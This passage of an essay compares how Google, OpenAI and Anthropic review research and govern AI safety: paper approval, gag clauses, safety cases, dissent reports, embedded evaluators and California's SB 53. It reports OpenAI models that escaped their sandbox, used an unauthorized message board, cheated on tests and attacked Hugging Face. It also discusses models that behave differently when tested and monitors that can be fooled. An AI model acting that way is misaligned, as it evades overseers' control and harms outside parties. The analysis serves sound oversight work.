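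A questionnaire that sorts papers for review can save most authors a wait and warn the others before they have written a paper. But it does not help an author who is told to withdraw a paper after full review, and it would not have met Gebru's demand to know who made such decisions and why.

Any relief from the questionnaire does not seem to have lasted, at least for some researchers. Nicholas Carlini, who studies security flaws in AI, joined Google Brain in 2018 and moved to Google DeepMind when Brain and DeepMind merged. When he left in March 2025, he wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years (Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*). The questionnaire may still have helped at first, since competition in AI became much fiercer after 2021 and gave Google new reasons to hold papers back.

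### DeepMind's rules of 2025

A month after Carlini left, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months, as summarized in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The delay applied to work the company considered strategic, and DeepMind blocked other papers completely.

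Google had a commercial reason for the change. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI then built its GPT models. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that a current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times they could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer paper to everyone today. Six months is about as long as Bell Labs kept the transistor secret while it prepared patents.

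According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A paper showing that Google's model is worse gives competitors little to copy, so avoiding embarrassment is a more likely motive than protecting a lead.

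Papers on flaws in OpenAI's models are harder to judge. An attacker could use such a flaw, so security researchers normally tell the affected company first and give it time to fix the problem. DeepMind said it followed this practice, known as responsible disclosure, according to *Shifting Tides*, a blog summary of the Financial Times report. But former staff said DeepMind also wanted to avoid seeming hostile to rivals (ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*). Either motive would lead to the same delay, so an author who was only told to wait could not know which one caused it.

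Carlini thought that research on security flaws should be open by default and that scientists should be able to write papers without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He wrote that he had kept publishing at DeepMind only because he was willing to force his way through "regardless of what the rules say". If that is right, DeepMind's rules did not reliably stop the papers it most wanted to stop, and mostly stopped papers by researchers who were less stubborn or less famous than he was.

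He moved to Anthropic, which he understood to publish safety research but keep its methods for training the best models private. He acknowledged receiving assurances that others might not get. This is one person's account, and he chose not to publish the details of his complaints. But his move fits the survey finding that scientists who most want to advance knowledge ask for the most compensation to give up publishing.

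### Five reasons to stop a paper

A company can have at least five reasons to change or withhold a paper, and these require different reviewers and remedies. At Google, authors could receive an instruction without learning which reason applied.

| Reason | Who can judge it | What would usually be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Product and patent staff | Cutting a detail or waiting for a patent application |
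| Legal exposure | Lawyers | Removing legal conclusions but keeping the results |
| Accuracy | Researchers in the same field | Corrections or added references |
| Dangerous detail | Safety and security specialists | Withholding a method, or waiting until someone has fixed a flaw |
| Reputation | Public relations staff and executives | Publishing the company's response alongside the paper |

In Gebru's case, Dean's email was about accuracy, while the document Bengio read to her also included complaints about the paper's tone and a defense of Google's products. She could have answered an objection about accuracy by adding references, but that would not have helped if product leaders simply disliked the conclusion. Dave and Dastin could not determine whether her paper had gone through the sensitive topics review.

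Unexplained refusals also make a lab's real safety decisions less effective. Suppose a lab blocks 20 papers a year, four because they contain dangerous details and 16 because they would embarrass the company or help a competitor. If it gives no reasons, an author whose paper it blocks should assume only a one in five chance that the reason was safety. She may then see little harm in describing the method to a friend at another lab. She would be more likely to keep quiet if a security specialist had told her which step was dangerous.

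Google has a legitimate interest in the accuracy of its staff's papers. Readers may take them as the company's view, and a careless paper could mislead readers about a technology that Google knows well. Dean said he wanted internal review to rival that of peer-reviewed journals. Journals often hide reviewers' names, so he had some reason to refuse to identify everyone he had consulted. But journals send authors the reviewers' comments and usually let them reply, as Stanford's ethics panel did with its anonymous comments. Google could have kept its reviewers anonymous and still given Gebru the document.

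The case for withholding dangerous details is stronger, because nobody can take back a published method. If a paper explained how to make a model ignore its safety training, the company could hold it back until developers had fixed the flaw, or publish the finding without the instructions. There was no such reason to withhold Gebru's paper, which surveyed risks that other researchers had already described. The paper on leaked training data was closer to this case, because attackers might have used its method to extract personal information, but the reported cuts were to its discussion of legal risks.

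Google DeepMind already has a Responsibility and Safety Council that monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments (Google DeepMind, 2025). If this council or a similar group decided only whether a paper was dangerous, and lawyers and public relations staff gave their own reasons in writing, an author would know whom to answer. She could also appeal an objection about reputation without seeming to dismiss a safety concern.

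In August 2026 Google was transferring its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, the department responsible for its dealings with governments, as reported in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics feared that the team would lose independence and access to the people building the models. Reporting to global affairs will also make it harder for the team to convince researchers that its objections are only about safety, though the move does not show that public relations concerns will override safety.

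### The lifetime ban on criticism

Employees who lose an internal dispute can sometimes leave and tell the public about it, as Gebru did. Many DeepMind employees in Britain had signed contracts that seemed to rule this out. The contracts contained a lifetime non-disparagement agreement, which forbids an employee to criticize the company. After two researchers resigned in October 2026 over Google's military work, their colleagues checked their own contracts for the clause, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

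The Washington Post reported the resulting protest on November 3, and Wilkins (2026) recounts its report in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Dozens of employees had joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee argued that the public often learns about harm from AI only when insiders speak out. Staff also petitioned their managers to remove the clause.

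Google told the Post that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and did not plan to enforce the agreement after people left. It had begun to drop the clause from new contracts but had not changed existing ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Later that week an executive also told UK staff that Google did not plan to enforce the agreement against former employees.

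The clause may never have been fully enforceable. Under British law, a contract cannot stop workers from making protected disclosures, such as those about a danger to health or safety. But an employee would have to be confident that her criticism qualified, and would risk a lawsuit against one of the world's richest companies. One of them told the Post, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

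Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, took that risk by publicly criticizing Google despite the agreement. She had left DeepMind in 2026 because Google supplied cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government. She told Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but "being sued by Google is different". Liguori objected to how a customer might use Google's products, and her own work on saving electricity was not dangerous, but the same clause would have covered a colleague who wanted to warn the public about an unsafe training run.

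Google's assurance removes much of the threat to former employees, but a later executive could withdraw it. The assurance also does not help current employees, who know the most about ongoing experiments. Google could delete the clause from existing contracts and still protect its trade secrets and dangerous technical details through a separate duty of confidentiality.

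## OpenAI's approval of training runs and the dispute over dissent

Google reviews papers after the research is over, but in September 2026 OpenAI proposed to review its riskiest research while it is under way. Under guidelines it published on September 28, a large reinforcement learning run could continue only after someone from another team had looked for flaws in the case for its safety and several senior leaders had each had the chance to stop it. Three days later OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its work on safety cases. The three wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

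### Who could stop a run before September

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy on its models' most dangerous capabilities. Like DuPont's toxicologists, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders, can only recommend safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. A model that reaches the "High" level of capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

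State attorneys general obtained safety and security commitments when OpenAI restructured, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring. The coalition describes safety as the narrow area where OpenAI's nonprofit kept total control, and argues that the nonprofit is therefore accountable for what went wrong in July 2026.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI said they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

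The disagreement matters because a single team can see risks that cross several subjects, and outsiders know whom to hold responsible. But as The Next Web acknowledged, a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Specialists who work beside the engineers may notice more. The breach in July doesn't settle the question, because it began while the Preparedness team still existed and having a central team did not prevent it.

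In July, OpenAI had also put safety and research under one vice president, Mia Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Chen wrote in a memo on the change that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint. Chen therefore oversaw both the people who wanted to train models quickly and those who might want to slow training down.

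### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, several OpenAI models escaped their closed environment, broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. They were mostly trying to cheat on the tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company had never meant to release. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's staff traced it to their own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

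One team at OpenAI had seen part of the problem two months earlier, in late May, when it noticed an agent using an unauthorized message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Staff repaired the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed within days.

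OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had probed the limits of their environment more often as the run went on. A reviewer who had read those records in June might have asked for a delay. But that reviewer would have had a harder job than OpenAI's investigators, who had already used what they learned from the breach to improve their monitors.

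### The pauses

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work in which they could run code or reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. Some outside experts told Fortune that the models might have entered a risk category that, under OpenAI's own rules, required a pause in their development (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026).

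On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a different unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later it announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest planned run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development for safety reasons. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the breach had made them more urgent.

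The two-week pause applied to models intended for deployment, so it would not have covered the research model behind the breach. OpenAI locked away that model's weights separately. The Next Web noted that the company has not said who decided on the August measures. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group's procedure worked or executives used their own judgment.

OpenAI stopped again in late September, when it announced a pause in training its latest models after more reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the same week it shelved a launch of Astra because the model had failed safety tests. These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will accept delays when it thinks the danger is serious, but weaker evidence about its review process, because the breach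 had already happened when the first pause began.

### What a training team would have to do

OpenAI published the new guidelines on the same day as this announcement or the day before, depending on the time zone. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜 at the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the process in detail.

The training team begins by writing a safety case with three parts. The first explains how the team has reduced the chance that training will teach the model to misbehave, for example by having people and AI agents look for tasks the model could pass by cheating. The second shows that the sandbox can contain the model, which requires repeated attempts to break the sandbox. The third covers the monitors that should catch misbehavior if the other measures fail. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what models do during training, evaluation and internal use, so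 that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

Three layers of protection are less reassuring if they tend to fail together. Suppose training fails to prevent misbehavior in one run in ten, and the sandbox and the monitors each fail one time in ten. If these failures were independent, all three would occur together in one run in 1,000. But a model able to escape a sandbox may also be good at fooling monitors. If the sandbox failed half the time when a model misbehaved, and the monitors missed half of those escapes, all three layers would fail in one run in 40. A safety case that treated the failures as independent would then understate the risk by a factor of 25.

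Someone outside the training team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to reply. In the example of a model that learns from long programming tasks, the dissenter might ask what the model does when a task has no solution. That question would have been useful before July. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the breach.

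The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. This is as strict as Facebook's rule that all five reviewers had to agree, but Facebook's group included experts in ethics, law and policy, whereas OpenAI's leaders all work on building or securing its models. If the reporting lines are the same as in July, the head of safety may also have to refuse a run that more senior research managers want. The three vetoes would then be a weaker check than the opinions of three independent people. Still, a safety leader who can veto a run in writing has more power than an adviser whom executives can ignore.

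卜 describes no appeal against a veto. A leader could therefore mistakenly end a safe run, and the training team would have to persuade that leader or wait for a new one. A frontier run may occupy a large team and much of a company's computing power, so wrongly stopping one would waste far more work and computing power than wrongly stopping a run in a university laboratory.

Even after approval, staff would have to carry out a plan to pause every affected run if they discovered a new security hole that undermined the safety case. Training would also stop automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. This improves on OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August, which relies on staff to pause the run, because it works even if no staff are awake. But acknowledging an alert is easier than resolving it, so staff would still need to apply the August rule.

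OpenAI wants to hold senior leaders responsible for the safety cases of their runs and for the response to any incident, and to include both in their performance reviews. That should make it harder to treat safety as another department's problem. It could also tempt a leader to call an incident a minor fault, much as Texas A&M counted only infections with symptoms. Such mislabeling would be easier to catch because the Safety and Security Committee would have access to the safety cases and auditors would get enough access to check them.

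After a serious incident, staff would be able to request the original records and samples of the misaligned model's behavior. OpenAI would publish its conclusions, tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and run experiments to find out how the behavior developed in training. It would also trace where it had used the model to produce training data or grade other models, because a model can pass on its faults even after a company switches it off.

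### Which rules are in force

OpenAI said in September that it was putting the recommendations into practice and expected to change them in the following weeks. It was still working on a framework to codify them. Several of the August measures were already mandatory.

| Measure | How OpenAI described it |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | Required in August 2026 |
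| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools | Required after August 7 |
| Stronger sandboxes for code written by models | Required in August, though staff had not finished moving all work to them |
| Pause if staff cannot clear a top-priority alert in 30 minutes | Expected of staff in August |
| Safety case, dissent report and individual vetoes | Guidelines in September, which OpenAI was putting into practice |
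| Automatic pause after an unacknowledged alert | Guideline in September, which OpenAI was putting into practice |

An engineer who runs code outside an approved sandbox is breaking a rule, but a manager who continued a run without a dissent report in early October might not have broken one, because OpenAI was still building the process for those reports. OpenAI also admitted that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because AI models develop new and complex behavior at each level of capability.

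### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers who had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) reported that the company linked the violations to work with an outside organization that evaluates AI, and that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

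Korbak, Wang and Balesni were closely involved in the work that the new guidelines depend on. Wang had helped lead the safety cases program. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluation group, during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. About a week after their dismissal, the three sent a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. The letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave their own account of each case.

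They wrote that Korbak had needed close contact with outsiders for an unprecedented investigation, that OpenAI was making up its policies as the investigation went on, and that he had tried to follow the rules in place at the time. Balesni had been seeking agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. He said he had kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

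An executive had given Wang access to an email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, told the executive within minutes. If this account is complete, dismissal was a very harsh response to a mistake she reported herself, but OpenAI may have had other evidence.

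The three also denied leaking details to The Information, a technology news site, about a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor. They said the leak had damaged their own work. Rumors were also circulating about a board-level memo, but nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" after they accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a statement on X, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies (The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026)).

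The main factual dispute is whether the policies were clear. The researchers' account is plausible for the Hugging Face investigation, since OpenAI had never handled anything like it. But people can break a clear rule about secrets even while other rules are changing, and a company that holds dangerous technology has good reason to be strict. OpenAI has the investigation's findings, and the three researchers have a strong interest in defending their reputations. An outsider can't tell who is right without the documents, and the answer may differ among the three.

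There is little evidence that OpenAI dismisses people merely for expressing concern in public. According to the letter, 394 of its employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, and OpenAI announced only three dismissals. The three may have been more exposed because their jobs involved dealing with outsiders. Employees doing similar work could reasonably worry about where the limits were, even if OpenAI was right about everything. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if "conduct that was considered normal last month" could now end a career, staff would have to guess.

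They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations and to reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company. They also wanted it to keep its promises to outside auditors and avoid changes that would make models harder to monitor. The first request would be easy to grant. Clear rules would protect OpenAI's secrets better than unclear ones, because a careful researcher would know what to withhold. They would also give people less reason to suspect that someone was dismissed for their opinions.

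### David Robinson's case for nuclear-style safeguards

In early October David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that this approach no longer works as AI becomes more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but said the company was moving too quickly from one launch to the next for them to take enough care.

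Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring, and that it would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage.

The July breach supports part of Robinson's argument. One team's observation did not reach the leaders who needed it, and the tests resumed. A procedure requiring someone to collect all known problems before a restart would have given OpenAI another chance to make the connection. The new guidelines would provide some of this backup, since the safety case, the dissent report and the vetoes give different people a chance to notice an error.

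The comparison with nuclear power works less well for predicting danger. Engineers know much about how a given type of reactor behaves and can use the same design for decades. An AI lab trains a new model because it expects the model to do things its predecessors couldn't. Small experiments, a form of trial and error, may be the only way to learn what a larger one will do. This is presumably why OpenAI continued smaller runs while its largest one was on hold. Robinson's objection is strongest where a failed experiment can hurt people outside the company.

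### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. On September 22, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for a company to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

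Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explained why such access mattered. Testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every model in use. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Evaluators who can see how staff train and use a model can more easily notice these problems.

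In November OpenAI agreed to pilots with four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the people and systems controlling them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

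Apollo will see selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms. They are better than the process Timnit Gebru went through at Google because Apollo can tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions.

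Information from employees is harder to publish. Apollo must either confirm it independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI that it is true. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. If Apollo can't find this in the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined a request and explain how this limits its findings, but it can't disclose the engineer's claim about the monitor.

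OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. It also provides for a delay before publication, which makes sense for a security flaw but is harder to justify for evidence that managers ignored a warning, since nobody can exploit that evidence. The assessors' right to complain in public may be their best protection in a dispute, but an organization hoping for another contract could hesitate to use it.

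Critics thought the pilots fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz also considered Altman's pledge unfulfilled, but welcomed the pilots and the choice of partners. He thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work than independent assessment.

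OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its staff said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and are getting access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A six-week pilot is a reasonable way to find out whether outsiders can work with secrets safely, but the limits on access could determine its outcome. In December Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

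The November terms partly address the dismissed researchers' complaint by making it clearer when staff may talk to certain outsiders. But an employee worried about a manager's decision is unlikely to want the company to know about the conversation beforehand. In late May, for example, an assessor with access to Slack might have seen a team discussing the message board, while one who could speak only to approved staff would have had to know which question to ask.

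### What California law protects

Employees with a serious concern can also go to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It protects frontier AI developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

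Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or certain colleagues who can investigate the problem. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. A contract can't lawfully prevent these reports, so a clause like DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism would not bar such a report in California. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported monthly updates on any investigation, and regularly inform the company's officers and directors.

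If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, which would be hard for a company whose rules were unclear. However, the act does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators or journalists. Korbak and Balesni would probably have had no protection for sharing information with an outside group, whatever their reasons, unless another law applied.

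The act also protects late warnings better than early ones. An engineer who saw agents using a message board in late May 2026, when a report would have been most useful, might not have had reasonable cause to foresee 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The act might not have covered her at all if her job was to train models rather than manage their risks.

OpenAI could reduce this gap itself. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking the framework can violate the act. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework predates the September guidelines and applied to models deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. If OpenAI added dissent reports for training runs to the framework, a safety employee could report a missing one without having to predict a catastrophe. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California is still working out how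 to implement the act, and its choices will affect rules elsewhere.

### Whether a duty to dissent can work

A dissent report makes criticism easier because its author is assigned to write it, and managers can't easily call someone disloyal for completing an assignment. The training team also has to respond to the report. When two employees warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring before the breach, the executives replied that the tests had to go quickly. If the employees had raised this in a dissent report, the reply would have been in a file that the board's committee could read.

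OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for how they handled information, not for disagreeing. If so, a researcher who writes a dissent report should be safe, since the report stays inside the company and goes to people entitled to see it. SB 53 may also protect her if she works on safety and identifies a catastrophic danger. She would therefore have a much clearer right to write a dissent report than to discuss the same problem with a friend at METR.

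But the leaders who receive the report also influence its author's career. She may remember that DuPont dismissed Wilhelm Hueper after he had done the experiments it hired him to do. The guidelines make training leaders' conduct part of their performance reviews but mention no special protection for the dissenter. A frightened author could write a mild report about small problems, or list every conceivable danger so that nobody could blame her later. Leaders would struggle to tell a timid report from one on a safe run, and a long list of improbable dangers would add to false stops.

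Fear can undo much of the benefit of a dissent report even if it silences only some dissenters. Suppose a safety case has a serious flaw that the leaders would notice on their own 20 percent of the time and a dissenter would find 50 percent of the time. If dissenters always report what they find, someone exposes the flaw 60 percent of the time. If fear keeps half of them quiet, this falls to 40 percent. That is still twice the rate without a dissent report, provided that the leaders keep looking for flaws themselves. If they rely entirely on the report, the rate drops to 25 percent.

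Under these assumptions, dissent reports would make matters worse only if leaders stopped checking and more than three in five of the dissenters who had found the flaw stayed silent out of fear. It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to introduce the reports before it has repaired trust with its staff. The reports would be more useful if someone outside the research organization chose their authors, and if the authors could send them straight to the board's committee. Dissenters would also need written permission to consult outside experts, since the person best able to find a flaw may not work at OpenAI.

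## Anthropic's scaling policy as a review system

OpenAI's September guidelines call for a safety case before a large training run continues. Anthropic's main safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, deal mostly with whole models and company-wide risks, and don't require researchers to ask permission for ordinary experiments. This saves researchers a lot of waiting, but several of the lapses Anthropic has disclosed happened in individual tests and training runs.

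### Levels borrowed from biosafety

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy used AI safety levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for containing organisms, and required stronger protections for models with more dangerous abilities. If Anthropic could not build those protections in time, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to an Anthropic statement quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

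Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes two levels of protection in use. Claude Sonnet 4 had level 2 protections, such as harmlessness training and a way for outsiders to report flaws. The more capable Claude Opus 4.6 had level 3 protections, which add controls against theft of the model's weights and classifiers, which are programs that work in real time to block help with chemical or biological weapons.

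Unlike a biologist, who can look up the risk group of yellow fever virus before starting work, an AI lab cannot look up the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic first tried to solve this with a safety margin. Its tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below a dangerous level even if the company scaled it up sixfold. In October 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It then dropped the fixed sixfold figure.

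Unlike a virus, a model may also recognize a test and behave differently, which distorts the measurement. Missing protections are harder to see in software than in a laboratory, where an inspector would probably soon notice a missing safety cabinet. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on those chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

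The analogy with biosafety levels still partly holds. A biologist in a level 3 laboratory works behind its protections without asking for new ones each time, and an AI researcher can likewise use a model whose weights the company already guards. But Anthropic now uses its AI safety levels only to describe its current protections. It found that listing controls for future models in advance was "overly rigid" and prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about a model's safety.

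### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to stop if it can't meet the stricter industry standard. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

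Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Critics replied that a commitment is supposed to hold when it becomes hard to keep. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some no longer trusted any lab's safety promises.

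The company's argument depends on the kind of harm a pause would prevent. Suppose reviewers would normally stop any project with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If they think there is a 90 percent chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway, stopping prevents only a tenth as much harm on average, and the threshold rises to about 9 percent. This reasoning can make sense for misuse, since a criminal whom Claude refuses may turn to another company's model. It is much weaker for accidents in the laboratory. If a model escapes from Anthropic during training, the escape is just as harmful even if a rival is also careless.

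OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 also suggests that a leading lab can stop briefly without waiting for its competitors. Anthropic's concern is reasonable because an open-ended pause would set a lab back far more, but it does not justify avoiding short delays to individual runs. Anthropic says it remains free to pause and would strongly consider doing so.

Anthropic also retained two conditional promises to delay development. If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Both promises require Anthropic to know a lot about other companies' secret work. Neither applies in the most likely situation, in which several labs are close together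 and some are careless.

### Who writes the assessment and who decides

The current policy covers two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. Assessments mainly follow a schedule, because Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

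Anthropic's own specialists write the risk report, and colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The company tested a version of this process in 2025, when its Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR both reviewed a pilot report on sabotage by AI (Anthropic, 2025). The internal criticism serves much the same purpose as OpenAI's dissent report. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) receive the criticism first, followed by the board, so directors can read the objections themselves.

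The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of its planned public offering.

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve the risk report and decide whether development or deployment continues | Need the board and Trust to approve the report if their case depends heavily on the risks other companies already pose |
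| Board | Approves changes to the policy | Usually receives a risk report after executives have approved it |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Requests outside reviews and approves the choice of reviewers | Only consulted on changes to the policy |
| Outside reviewers | Criticize the report and its redactions in public | Cannot stop a project |
| Staff | Report possible violations, anonymously if they wish | Have no vote on the decision |

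The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development decisions, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints about violations. Giving one person all these jobs makes it easier to get a quick answer, but it also lets that person influence both the policy and the judgment of whether someone violated it. The Trust could provide a check by replacing directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. By August, the Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of a risk report, though Anthropic had arranged reviews itself.

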